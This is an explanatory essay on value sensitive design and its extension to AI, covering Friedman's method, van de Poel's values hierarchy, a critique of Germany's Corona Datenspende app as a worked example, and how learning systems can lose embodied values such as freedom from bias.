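# Value Sensitive Design and Artificial Intelligence

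## What value sensitive design is and how it works

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, began developing it in the mid-1990s. Her main partners were Peter Kahn, a developmental psychologist, and Alan Borning, a computer scientist. David Hendry, of the university's Information School, joined later. He and Friedman wrote a book, now in its second edition (2026), that the Value Sensitive Design Lab calls the definitive account of the method. Designers have used VSD on web browsers, city-planning software and medical implants, among other things. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes fourteen techniques used in VSD. Philosophers at TU Delft in the Netherlands pursue a related approach called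 design for values.

Value sensitive design starts from the position that a technology's design makes some uses easier than others, but people still decide what to do with it. Friedman, Kahn and Borning call this position "interactional" in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, a 2006 chapter. They reject both the view that a tool does good or harm only through its user and the view that designers determine a technology's effects by building values into it. A screwdriver, for example, is good for turning screws, passable for prying things open and useless as a ladle. Similarly, an office calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy for colleagues to hold one another to account and hard for any of them to keep something private.

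### Values, stakeholders and tensions

The 2006 chapter defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, which is broad enough to include both morning tea and clean air. The 2017 survey defines it more tightly as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. Dropping the word "consider" may have been only an editorial change, but the newer wording leaves room for people to be wrong about what matters.

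Direct stakeholders are the people and organizations who use a system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are everyone else whom the system affects. With computerized medical records, doctors, nurses and insurers are direct stakeholders, and patients, whose private information the records contain, are indirect ones. One person can be both, like a city planner who uses planning software at work and lives in a neighborhood it helped to shape. The indirect group could include almost everybody, since almost any system affects most people a little. As a rule of thumb, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. Designers should also be able to explain why they left a group out.

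A value tension is a case in which serving one value, or one group's values, works against another. In the chapter's example, an elderly person living under a video monitoring system is happy for the family to know that visitors come, so that nobody worries, but does not want them to know who the visitors are. Friedman and colleagues advise treating such a tension as a constraint on the design and looking for a version that serves both sides. Here, a system might report a visit without showing the visitor's face. They acknowledge that sometimes no such version exists, and the stakeholders then have to discuss how to resolve the tension.

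### Three kinds of investigation

Value sensitive design consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers repeat and interleave. An early project on browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows how these investigations connect.

Conceptual investigation is mostly reading and argument. Designers identify the stakeholders and the values at stake, and work out what those values mean and how to weigh them against each other. The resulting definition should be precise enough to judge a product by. For cookies, the value was informed consent, and Friedman's team drew its components from the ethics of research on human subjects. Users must receive and understand accurate information about likely harms and benefits, be competent to decide, be free from coercion, and have a clear chance to accept or decline.

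A technical investigation focuses on the technology itself, either an existing one or one that the designers are building to support a value. The team used its five criteria to evaluate successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default, and their information about cookies left out the harms and benefits. So the team modified the Mozilla browser to show each new cookie as a colored entry in a sidebar, with red for third-party cookies. Users could click on an entry to manage the cookie.

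Empirical investigations study people using any method from the social sciences, including interviews, surveys, experiments and even heart-rate monitoring. Designers use them to learn how stakeholders understand a value and rank it against others, whether stakeholders do what they say, and whether a finished design works. Trials of the modified browser revealed a problem that the team had missed in its reading. People who are constantly asked for consent grow numb to the requests and start answering automatically, so their consent means very little. The team therefore added "minimal distraction" to its definition of informed consent. Friedman and colleagues insist on running the investigations in rounds because testing a prototype can change the concept behind it, as it did here.

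### The camera over the plaza

The best example of why indirect stakeholders matter is a study in which Kahn, Friedman and others explored whether a screen could substitute for a window in offices without one. They mounted a high-definition camera on a university building, above a plaza with a fountain, and covered the window of an office below it with a 50-inch plasma screen showing the same scene live. Earlier psychological research suggested that a view of nature lowers stress and helps patients recover from surgery, so the values at stake seemed to be the office worker's health, emotional well-being and creativity.

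Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2008), in *A Plasma Display Window?*, gave 30 people the real window, 30 the screen and 30 a blank wall. Their main physiological measure was how fast heart rates recovered from mild stress. Heart rates recovered faster with the real window than with the wall, but the screen was no better than the wall. People who used such screens at work still liked them. Friedman, Freier and colleagues (2008), in *Office Window of the Future?*, followed staff in seven inside offices for sixteen weeks, and the staff reported feeling better and more connected to the world outside.

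People crossing the plaza appeared on a screen in a stranger's office. *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 750 of them. Just over half were surprised to learn of the camera, but only 22% called it a violation of their privacy (27% of the women and 17% of the men). The survey then listed seven places where the screen might be, from an office in the same building to millions of homes around the world. Of the respondents, 45% found all seven acceptable and 16% found none acceptable. The share who objected ranged from 24% for an office with its own window to 47% for an apartment half a mile away.

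Among respondents whose answers varied with the place, more objected to viewing from the single nearby apartment (80%) than from thousands of homes in the same city (66%). A possible reason from the interviews is that, with many people watching, someone might come to help in an emergency. One interviewee found a viewer in Tokyo less creepy than one nearby, who could turn up in person.

The team interviewed 120 people in four groups of 30, each half women. One group was in the plaza, one sat in the office with the screen, and two sat in the office without the screen and imagined having it. For each of the seven placements, at most one of the fifteen men at the screen objected, while 13% to 40% of the men in the plaza did, depending on the placement. Women objected at similar rates in the plaza and at the screen. Men who only imagined having the screen answered much like the men in the plaza,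 so actually sitting in front of it made the worry go away.

A design team that had talked only to the men at the screen would have concluded that nobody minded. The people outside could also describe experiences that users of the screen don't have, such as finding out that they had been on view or being unable to look back at whoever was watching. Some interviewees thought a real window was fair because people can see through it in both directions. Still, the division between watcher and watched is less sharp than the study's title implies. Women at the screen raised the lack of notice or consent in 61% of their objections, and the staff in the sixteen-week trial also worried about the people on camera.

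Friedman and colleagues say their figures may be an upper bound because the groups were small, nine in ten interviewees were between 18 and 25, and the questions steered people toward privacy. Of the 165 people who saw a privacy violation, 36% said that a sign at the fountain, the obvious cheap remedy, would not fix it. Weighed against the heart-rate results, these findings make the case for the screen fairly weak, at least if it is meant to relieve stress.

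### Thirteen values, or whatever people name

The researchers set out to study privacy at the plaza. It is one of thirteen values that Friedman and colleagues list as often at stake in the design of computer systems.

| Value | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | The right to hold, use, manage, profit from and pass on an object or information |
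| Privacy | A person's say over what others may learn about them |
| Freedom from bias | The absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Everyone's ability to use the technology successfully |
| Trust | Expectations among people who can show good will, be vulnerable and feel betrayed |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act toward one's own goals |
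| Informed consent | Voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands what is involved |
| Accountability | The ability to trace an action to a person or institution |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration |
| Identity | A person's sense of who they are over time |
| Calmness | A peaceful, composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without ruining ecosystems for later generations |

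People disagree about whether designers should start from a list like this or from what stakeholders tell them. A list helps designers remember values they might overlook, including those of people nobody can interview, but its makers' interests shape what it includes. Friedman and colleagues say that their list is incomplete and that its entries overlap. They took the first nine values largely from two traditions in moral philosophy, one concerned with duties and rights and the other with consequences, and added the last four because of their connection to system design. *Moral and Technical Imagination*, a later set of slides by Friedman about drones, shows eighteen values, including wildness and healing but not accountability or informed consent. It seems best to treat any such list as a set of reminders, which is all Friedman and colleagues claim for theirs in the 2006 chapter.

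The chapter also claims that some values exist in every culture and only their form varies. For example, Inuit families in an igloo have no separate rooms, but they have customs that protect privacy. The claim is plausible, but such an abstract idea of privacy gives a designer very little guidance on what to build.

Asking people has its own weaknesses. Friedman and colleagues warn that people use many concepts they cannot explain when asked, and recommend asking about a concrete event or a hypothetical situation instead. Even then, the answer can depend on where the person is sitting, as it did for the men in the plaza study. Counting answers also cannot settle a moral question. If 78% of passers-by see no violation of privacy, the other 22% may still have a just complaint, and the chapter itself accepts that no "ought" follows from an "is". Critics object that VSD has no ethical theory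 to connect the two.

In designing UrbanSim, software that simulates how a city will grow under different policies, Borning's team committed to fairness, accountability and support for democracy. They left all other values, from affordable housing to room for business, to the stakeholders, who could pick the indicators that mattered to them, such as the acres of rural land lost each year. Some residents cared about walkable streets, and modeling walking required a much finer map than modeling cars. Dividing the values this way is sensible, though it suits software for comparing plans better than it would suit a system that has to apply one setting to everybody.

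### Bias in computer systems

The 2006 chapter discusses freedom from bias in terms taken from a 1996 analysis of bias in computer systems by Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. That analysis defines bias as systematic unfairness toward individuals or groups and identifies three sources of it. Friedman discussed these sources again with Justin Hendrix in *What Are We Building, and Why?*, a December 2023 podcast from the outlet Tech Policy Press.

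Pre-existing bias comes from society, as when a program reproduces redlining, the practice of denying services such as loans to certain neighborhoods. Technical bias comes from an engineering decision that looks harmless. For example, a database might list people waiting for organs in alphabetical order and show the first twenty names on the screen. Staff tend to stop looking once they find a match, so a patient called Zimmerman waits longer than one called Adams. Emergent bias appears when people use a system on a population, or in a culture, that its designers did not have in mind. This is a problem for any method that concentrates on design, because no inspection before release is sure to find emergent bias.

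### Friedman on AI

Friedman's views on AI are distinct from those of the scholars who apply her method to it. She argued in *Agents of Value*, her keynote to a 2013 conference on autonomous agents, that software acting on people's behalf must in some meaningful way understand what those people consider important in life. She did not think it obvious how to build such software. She proposed using her method's existing tools: stakeholder analysis, written scenarios of a technology in use, and a deck of prompt cards for designers.

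By the 2023 conversation, her attention had moved to scale and speed. She told Hendrix that an engineer who builds the alphabetical organ list today is negligent because the profession now knows better, whereas a building collapse is a tragedy rather than negligence if nobody knew how to build for that kind of earthquake. She said the field was at "the very beginning" of developing methods for catching bias early. She wanted engineers to keep examining systems after release, as they inspect bridges for cracks, and she wanted people who never use the technology to have a non-technical way to report harm.

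Beyond bias, she worried that if people everywhere rely on the same language systems for everyday tasks, their ways of thinking may converge and some human variety may disappear, though she cited no study for this. She compared building a society on AI before working out how to meet its demands for energy, water and minerals to building nuclear plants before solving the problem of waste. As a student, she had heard nuclear engineers promise a solution within ten years. She also pointed out that somebody can have an idea one afternoon, release it the next morning and have hundreds of thousands of users by evening, which leaves no time for wisdom. She suggested that regulation might slow things down substantially, but did not know what rules would do it.

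Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist at the same university who measures bias in language models, took part in the conversation and attributed the difficulty instead to limited access to data. She said a few companies hold the data on how people use generative AI, and outsiders cannot easily assess the harms without it.

Friedman has kept to these themes since. In the UW Tech Policy Lab's *‘StarTalk’ welcomes Co-Director emeritus to discuss human values and tech* (2025), she discusses how human values and AI might coexist. Communitech's *Intense AI is irresponsible engineering* covers a University of Waterloo event where she grouped AI with nuclear energy and plastics as technologies whose human and environmental effects engineers should weigh at the start of design. In September 2026, the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026) quoted her as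 saying that engineers often protest that they are technical people, not moral philosophers. Her slides on drones advise engineers to "Have the courage NOT to build."

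## Turning values into requirements for an AI system

To build a value such as privacy or fairness into a product, engineers first have to settle what the value means for that product, and then what the product must do as a result. Translating values into requirements in this way is central to design for values at TU Delft. In *Design for values* (2024), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel uses this term for any method that deals with moral values systematically and from the start of a design, including VSD.

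Van de Poel borrows Friedman's definition of a value but makes it stricter. He points out that some people consider it important to treat others differently because of their race, and that this does not make discrimination valuable. He defines values as what people have reason to care about, whether or not they do. A design team should therefore examine what stakeholders say they value, for instance in a joint moral discussion, and stay open to values that nobody mentioned. People also disagree about what they have reason to value, so the team still has to make a judgment.

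### The values hierarchy

Two people who want a health app to protect privacy may want different apps, because they may mean different things by privacy. Van de Poel describes three meanings. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need a screen where they can choose who sees what and change those choices later. If it means that information goes only where people would normally consider it appropriate, a doctor should see medical data but an employer should not. The designers have to work out these expectations beforehand and build them into the app.

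Van de Poel calls choosing among the possible meanings of a value "conceptualizing" it, and the choice depends little on the product. "Specifying" a value means translating it into requirements for one product in one setting. In 2013 he proposed the values hierarchy as a tool for specifying values, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm here is a property or capability that the product needs to support the value.

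In *Designing for human rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) use privacy to illustrate the hierarchy. They turn it into three norms: informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have one's data erased. Informed consent then becomes a requirement that users actively opt in, and confidentiality becomes a requirement for a type of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting them.

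A designer can read the hierarchy upward by asking what a requirement is for. The requirement may be a means to the norm above it, a goal that contributes to that norm, a condition that makes it possible, or a way to remove an obstacle to it. This can reveal the values behind an existing design, even if its makers never wrote them down.

No level of the hierarchy follows logically from the one above it. In another setting, consent might be a poor interpretation of privacy or irrelevant to it. The hierarchy is useful mainly for locating disagreements, which may be about how important privacy is, whether it requires consent, or whether ticking a box counts as consent. It does not prove that the requirements at the bottom are enough to secure the value at the top.

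### Starting from human rights

Aizenberg and van den Hoven take the values at the top of the hierarchy from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They put human dignity first, followed by freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life. The next level contains values more familiar from debates about AI: non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and safety. They chose the Charter because it is the most widely shared set of values that EU members have formally adopted, and they accept that other societies may choose differently. They treat the rights as moral values rather than case law, so the resulting requirements can go further than current law.

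Starting from dignity and freedom changes what designers look for. Software that scores employees might pass a statistical test for bias. Aizenberg and van den Hoven would still object if employees could not contest their scores, because they would then have to conform to the software's criteria for a good employee. They also want designers to ask what else a task achieves. A robot may be able to lift a patient out of bed safely, but lifting also helps a caregiver get to know the patient, who may then be more honest about symptoms.

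The lower levels come from stakeholders, through VSD's conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. If no design satisfies an important norm, designers can trace which right would suffer. Aizenberg and van den Hoven conclude that the responsible choice is then not to use AI, much as regulators expect a bridge or an airplane to meet a safety standard. This rule is demanding, and how much it would exclude depends on questions they leave open: who picks the stakeholders, how to tell when stakeholders agree, and whether an outside body should certify the process.

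### Four values and seven principles for AI

In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) set out to adapt VSD to AI. They hold that Friedman's thirteen values are not enough, because AI raises ethical problems that older information technology raises less or not at all. A system that learns may acquire features that nobody intended, and people may be unable to see how it did so. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want each project to begin with a list of values made for AI and to add any others that stakeholders bring up.

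They take their list from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which named four principles:

- **Respect for human autonomy:** people should not hand too many decisions over to machines.
- **Prevention of harm**, also called non-maleficence: designers should understand a system's abilities and limits well enough to head off risks, including risks to privacy.
- **Fairness:** AI should help to undo past discrimination, spread its benefits and create no new injustices.
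- **Explicability:** people should be able to understand how the system works, and somebody should answer for it.

These four differ less from Friedman's list than the argument implies, since the list already included autonomy, human welfare, freedom from bias and accountability. The real addition is that people should be able to understand how the system works. Leaving that out is a serious omission for machine learning, but one more entry in the list would have fixed it.

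The four principles are too abstract to build from, so the hierarchy needs a middle level. For this level, Umbrello and van de Poel use the seven principles of "AI for social good" (AI4SG) that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues had proposed. They match each principle to the EU principles it serves.

| AI4SG principle | What it asks for | EU principle served |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | Set requirements that a test could show the system to fail, and release it in stages as it proves safe enough | Prevention of harm |
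| Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Keep people from gaming the system by feeding it the inputs that produce the result they want | Fairness |
| Receiver-contextualized intervention | Fit the system's interventions to users' abilities, wishes and circumstances, and give users options | Autonomy |
| Receiver-contextualized explanation and transparent purposes | Be open about the system's aims, and explain its workings in terms its audience can follow | Explicability |
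| Privacy protection and data subject consent | Handle and store data in ways that respect the people they describe | Autonomy, prevention of harm |
| Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant variables, and stand-ins for them, that would bias the results | Fairness |
| Human-friendly semanticization | Let AI help people make sense of things without imposing arbitrary or narrow meanings on them | Autonomy, explicability |

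Umbrello and van de Poel argue that the seven principles can serve as norms because Floridi's team framed them as imperatives. A designer starts from one of the four values, picks the principles that are relevant to it and derives requirements from them. The principles have no order of priority and partly depend on one another.

The seven principles are an uneven set. Privacy is itself a value on Friedman's list, and releasing a system in stages is more a way to run a project than a property of the product. Fixing the middle level in advance also fits poorly with the idea that norms depend on the setting. Umbrello and van de Poel avoid this problem by letting each project decide which principles to combine and how to apply them, which makes the seven something like a checklist. The checklist can be reused for different systems, and *Responsible nudging for social good* (Capasso and Umbrello,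 2022) applies the principles in the same way to personalized health advice from digital assistants such as Amazon's Alexa.

### Values to promote and values to respect

A system could satisfy all seven principles and still benefit no one. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore add the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include good health and strong institutions, as aims for designers. They regard these goals as the best approximation of what people collectively want for society.

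Values taken from these goals are promoted values, which designers turn into criteria to meet as far as possible. The four EU principles are respected values, which designers turn into constraints that any acceptable design must meet. Suppose one version of an app maps an epidemic very accurately but exposes patients' names, and another is less accurate but keeps the names safe. If health and privacy were both criteria, a large enough gain in accuracy could make up for the exposure. Treating privacy as a constraint rules out the first version, however accurate it is.

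Designers need both values to respect and values to promote. Without values to respect, a company can use a worthy goal to excuse a system that violates basic principles. Umbrello and van de Poel call this ethical whitewashing and say the danger is already visible on some large companies' websites. Without values to promote, designers may avoid most harms and still produce something with no social benefit. Stakeholders and the local setting supply further values, which mainly affect how designers translate the other values into requirements.

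The division is hard to apply, partly because some values belong to both groups. Umbrello and van de Poel, for example, link both fairness and autonomy to the UN goal on peace, justice and strong institutions. The sensible solution is probably to set a minimum for these values and then aim for more. Someone still has to choose that minimum, since few data sets are entirely free of bias. The UN goals are also so broad that the developers of almost any health app could claim it promotes one.

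### Four phases and a coronavirus app

Umbrello and van de Poel organize the work into four phases, which designers repeat as needed. They illustrate the phases with Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app that the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, released on April 7, 2020.

Designers begin with context analysis, examining what prompted the project and how local conditions affect people's understanding of the values. The app's context was the pandemic, in which Umbrello and van de Poel saw a tension between protecting public health and keeping the economy going. They thought tracing infections might ease that tension by letting people travel and work again.

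In the value identification phase, they chose good health and well-being as the value to promote and the four EU principles as the values to respect. Under prevention of harm, they worried that data sorted by postal code could lead to discrimination against whole areas, even without names. For values specific to the setting, they drew on the public debate about tracing apps, which included concerns that employers or public transport might make an app compulsory in practice and that people might switch off their phones to hide contacts. Sixty Dutch scientists and experts had warned in an open letter of stigma, threats to freedom of association, and a false sense of security that would make people careless about keeping their distance.

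Umbrello and van de Poel show how designers formulate requirements by tracing non-maleficence down the hierarchy. Under the privacy principle, they require clear terms of use in the app's interface and pseudonyms in place of donors' names. Under situational fairness, they require designers to avoid data sets that could produce bias concerning lower-income neighborhoods. They also require a way for people to correct or erase their data, citing EU data protection law. They present this as one of many possible routes.

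Prototyping, the last phase, covers people's behavior as well as the software. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend starting with very small trials and gradually enlarging them, as in drug trials. They extend the phase over the system's whole life, and if a trial reveals a new value, the cycle starts again. The emergency made it tempting for the institute to go straight to release, which Umbrello and van de Poel thought might be unwise.

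### How well the example fits

Umbrello and van de Poel acknowledge that they worked out their example after the app was already in use. It therefore does not test their method. They report no interviews with donors, and no design decision depended on their analysis. For example, the institute had used pseudonyms since the day the app was released.

They also wrongly describe Corona Datenspende as a contact-tracing app. At the launch, the Robert Koch Institute stated in *Mit Daten von Fitnessarmbändern und Smartwatches mehr über die Verbreitung des Coronavirus* that the app did not trace contacts. It collected pulse, sleep and activity data from people's fitness bands and smartwatches, along with their age, sex, height, weight and postal code, which was the only location data it asked for. The institute looked for signs of fever in these data and planned to publish a map of possible infections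 by postal code.

Germany's tracing app was a different product, the Corona-Warn-App, which became available on June 16, 2020 (Kutschera, *Die Corona-Warn-App*). It used Bluetooth to measure how close two phones were and for how long (Landessportbund Hessen, *FAQ Corona-Warn-App*).

Most of the objections from the tracing debate therefore do not apply to the donation app. It kept no record of meetings, so it posed little threat to freedom of association, and nobody could hide a meeting by switching off a phone. It could not reliably diagnose anyone, so an employer or a train company would have had nothing useful to check. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in a review of the German apps, listed pressure from employers as a problem for the Corona-Warn-App, while its concerns about the donation app included the institute's direct access to fitness data. A map showing few fevers nearby could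 create a false sense of security, but this is less likely than with an app that warns individuals. The objection about stigma does apply, at the level of postal codes. Treating the donation app like a tracing app was a mistake in context analysis, the phase on which all the others depend.

Outsiders documented problems with the app within two weeks of its release. Tschirsich, Jäger and Zilch (2020) examined it for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, in *Blackbox-Sicherheitsbetrachtung Corona-Datenspende-App des RKI*. They found that, for every source except Apple Health, the institute's server fetched the data directly from the tracker's manufacturer or Google Fit and assigned pseudonyms only afterward. To fetch the data, the server stored credentials that gave access to donors' full fitness histories and, with several providers, their full names. An intruder could have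 used these credentials to identify donors.

The app thus met the requirement for pseudonyms but did not give donors the protection that pseudonyms are meant to provide. Reading the hierarchy upward, from the requirement to its purpose, would have helped. If pseudonyms are meant to prevent anyone from identifying a donor, the donor's phone should assign them before sending any data, as Tschirsich and colleagues recommended.

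The requirements for pseudonyms and erasure also conflicted. Because the institute did not know who its donors were, a donor who wanted data erased could only quote the pseudonym. Under the Robert Koch Institute's privacy notice of June 2020, anyone who lost the pseudonym could no longer demand deletion. Tschirsich and colleagues pointed out that a stranger who learned it might be able to claim the donor's rights. Designers would not see this conflict in a hierarchy that lists pseudonyms and erasure side by side.

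The same review found that outsiders could easily invent donors in any postal code and send in false readings. The government intended to use the results to decide on local restrictions, so someone could in theory have faked an outbreak to disrupt a factory. The AI4SG principle on manipulated predictors covers this danger, but Umbrello and van de Poel did not apply it to the app.

They applied situational fairness only to a limited extent. Donors needed a smartwatch or a similar device, which already made them unrepresentative. A later study, *Situational pathogen avoidance mediates the impact of social connectedness on preventive measures*, surveyed people through the app and found that 99% of its sample had been vaccinated, against 70–77% of the German population. The gap suggests that these donors were unusual, although vaccination is not a measure of income. Taking a rule against skewed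 data sets seriously would have required statistical corrections or cast doubt on the whole project.

Computer scientists at the University of Bremen studied donors' attitudes separately. They found users surprisingly willing to share their data and drew up recommendations for future crisis technology, as the university reported in *High willingness to share health data*. But users are only the direct stakeholders. Residents of a postal code that the map marked as feverish may have had the most reason to object, whether or not they had installed the app.

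After release, the institute's team came close to following the principle of falsifiability by comparing its fever estimates with confirmed cases. *Feverish reloaded*, a post on the Corona-Datenspende blog, describes how the team revised its algorithm to remove the effects of weather and season. One winter the estimates drifted from the case counts again, and the team announced another revision in Corona-Datenspende's *Fighting the weather*.

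The data also had a use beyond the fever map. In *Wearable data reveals distinct characteristics of individuals with persistent symptoms*, Ledebur, Wiedermann and colleagues (2025) studied 50 donors who had lasting fatigue and shortness of breath after an infection. At least three weeks before they fell ill, these donors already had higher resting heart rates than two comparison groups and took about 3,000 fewer steps a day. This finding contributes to health, the value that Umbrello and van de Poel said the app promoted, but it did not come from their method. The app is also a weak example of the problem that led them to adapt VSD, since the fever algorithm changed only when the team revised it.

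## Keeping values in place when a system learns and changes

Unlike the fever algorithm, a system that keeps learning after release could lose a value without anyone modifying the system. To check for this, people need a way to tell whether the system had the value in the first place. Under a test Van de Poel proposed in 2020, a system embodies a value if it serves that value because people designed parts of it to do so.

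### Intended, embodied and realized values

A technology embodies a value only if it was designed to serve that value and does serve it. A sea dike embodies safety, because engineers built it to hold back floods and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly made pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it does not help patients, although its designers meant it to.

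Intended values are those designers aim for, embodied values are those a system achieves under proper use because it was designed to achieve them, and realized values are those that come about in practice. Van de Poel judges a system by its embodied values because designers with good intentions can still make a useless product, and what happens in practice may have little to do with the design. For example, one fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since the cause may be misuse or freak conditions.

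Designers can learn what needs fixing by seeing how the system works in practice. If the design is sound but the results are poor, changing how people use the system may be enough. If the design falls short, engineers have to change it. If the system turns out to discriminate in a way nobody had considered, the designers need to add fairness to the values they aim for.

Van de Poel applies the test to whole sociotechnical systems, meaning a technology, the people who work with it and the rules they follow. AI adds two building blocks, artificial agents and technical norms, to the usual three. The table shows what all five might be in a tax office that uses AI to choose which returns to check.

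| Building block | Example in the tax office | Where its values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artifacts | Computers and case-file software | Designers build them in |
| Human agents | Inspectors, managers | People have values of their own |
| Institutions | Rules for staff, such as how to handle an objection | People write or develop rules to serve a value |
| Artificial agents | The program that learns which returns to flag | Designers build them in, but the program may adapt |
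| Technical norms | Coded limits on what the program may do | Designers build them in, and can make them unchangeable |

A system embodies a value if it serves that value when people and programs follow its rules, and if it does so because of parts designed to serve it. Not every part has to embody the value. The test therefore works for systems that nobody designed as a whole, and most systems are of this kind.

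It also means that a fair algorithm does not guarantee a fair system. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) uses the example of an algorithm that looks for welfare fraud. Its fairness depends partly on which of several conflicting statistical measures the designers choose. It also depends on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and whether people can appeal.

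Van de Poel uses the term "disembodiment" for cases where an AI system adapts itself so that, under normal circumstances, it no longer serves a value it once embodied.

### Do the designers' intentions matter?

The philosopher Michael Klenk objects to making a technology's values depend on its designers' intentions. Intentions can't be seen, and the product rarely reveals them. For example, a designer may have chosen wood because it was cheap, local or pleasant to touch. Two manufacturers could also make identical objects with different aims, and the objects might then have different values under van de Poel's test. Finally, designers form their intentions before a product is used, and people keep finding new uses for it afterward.

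Klenk would ask instead what an object enables people to do in ordinary circumstances, and whether there is reason to welcome that. An assault rifle makes killing easy, which counts against it whatever its maker intended. Philosophers call such possibilities for action affordances. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, agrees with Klenk that accounts based on designed properties have problems both in finding out what value an object has and in explaining what gives it that value.

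Van de Poel raises a hard case for his own test, a recommender system, which suggests things to read or watch. Its designers wanted to serve customers, but it systematically helps to create echo chambers and spread falsehood. Since nobody intended this, the test implies that the system does not embody untruth, which he admits may seem mistaken. He still requires intent, because otherwise every bread knife would embody killing. But he argues that once a harm keeps recurring, the designers have a duty to redesign the system to avoid it, and that until they do, the system fails to embody a positive value. He adds that redesign can give a technology new values, and that users can contribute by developing new uses and sharing them.

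The bread-knife argument is weaker than it looks, because Klenk can take into account how easily and how normally an object leads to an action. A spoon can kill too, but only in absurd circumstances. The point about duty is better, since it identifies who should act, but it doesn't help much before anyone notices the harm. The definition of disembodiment has a related gap, because a system can lose only a value that somebody built in. A recommender whose designers never thought about truth could therefore drift toward falsehood without disembodying any value. It makes sense for someone inspecting a running system to check first whether it serves the value now, and to look at the designers' intentions later, when working out what to repair.

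Other critics reject the idea of "embedding" values. They hold that technology and society shape each other, a view known as co-production, and that values are meanings people give to things, not parts of code. One of their examples is a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, which a social network showed to fewer women than men. The network auctioned its advertising space, and companies selling products bid more to reach young women, so showing them the job advertisement cost more. The bias came from the code, the auction and the advertisers' priorities together, and a programmer looking only at the code could easily miss it.

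This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats fairness as a software feature. It applies less to van de Poel, whose building blocks include people and rules. Kudina and van de Poel also call the relation between the technical and moral sides of AI "co-productive". The more serious challenge is that the meaning of a value changes. The critics point out that respect for persons came to require informed consent in medical experiments only in the 1970s. A system that kept to an earlier idea of respect would fall short of today's standard, so designers cannot preserve a value just by fixing its definition.

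### A tax office that learns from its own checks

Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax department that builds a neural network to pick out returns for closer inspection. The network could learn from inspectors' past choices or from feedback on which checks uncovered fraud. To prevent bias, the department removes ethnicity from the data, along with stand-ins for it such as postal codes. Bias can still come from unrepresentative data or from the inspectors' prejudices. Even without these, the network may behave as if it followed a biased rule, though nobody wrote that rule or could find it by inspecting the network.

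They give no figures, so the numbers below are invented to show how a bias could arise without anyone being prejudiced. Two districts file 10,000 returns each, and 10% of the returns in each district contain errors. In the first year the office checks 500 returns per district. It should find about 50 faulty returns in each, but by chance it finds 55 in District A and 45 in District B. A gap at least that large would occur about 30% of the time. Suppose the network can still tell the districts apart through some combination of other variables, and divides the next year's 1,000 checks between them in proportion to the faulty returns found in each.

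| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns filed each year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Returns with errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checks, year 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors found, year 1 | 55 | 45 |
| Checks, year 2 | 550 | 450 |
| Errors the office can expect to find, year 2 | 55 | 45 |
| Share of returns checked, year 2 | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Expected finds per 100 checks, year 2 | 10 | 10 |

District A's expected finds in the second year are higher only because it gets more checks, since 10% of 550 is 55. But they match the first year's finds, so they seem to confirm that District A has more errors. Nothing in the process moves the split back toward 500 each. Chance will typically shift it by about five percentage points a year in either direction, and the next year's checks will follow. About 495 taxpayers with correct returns are checked in District A, against 405 in District B. By van de Poel's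 definition, the network has disembodied freedom from bias.

A manager who watched only the total number of errors found would see no problem, because the total stays at about 100. Monitoring the share of returns checked in each district reveals the gap between 5.5% and 4.5%, and the number of errors found per 100 checks then shows that the gap is unjustified.

Restoring the first-year model would not fix the problem. If that model learns from the department's records, which show 110 finds in District A and 90 in District B, it will split the checks 550 to 450 again. Every entry may be true, but the totals leave out how many checks it took to reach them. The office would have to account for the number of checks, and also check a random sample of returns at the same rate in both districts, so that some of its evidence does not depend on the network's choices. Even then the correction takes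 time, because the chance gap from the first year still counts in the two-year results, which are about 10.5 errors per 100 checks in District A and 9.5 in District B.

Umbrello and van de Poel suggest making the network optimize for fairness as well as for catching fraud. This would work here if the department defined fairness as equal check rates, but the skewed split would count as fair if the department defined fairness as checks in proportion to errors found.

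### Monitoring, redesign and meta-values

The broader remedy is the lifelong monitoring and redesign that Umbrello and van de Poel include in their last phase. De Reuver and colleagues, among them van de Poel, explain why more careful forecasting before release would not be enough. More information would reduce epistemic uncertainty, but ontological uncertainty remains even with full information because the future uses of a technology are not yet settled. Their main example is the digital platform. The maker of a phone's operating system cannot know which apps other companies will invent for it.

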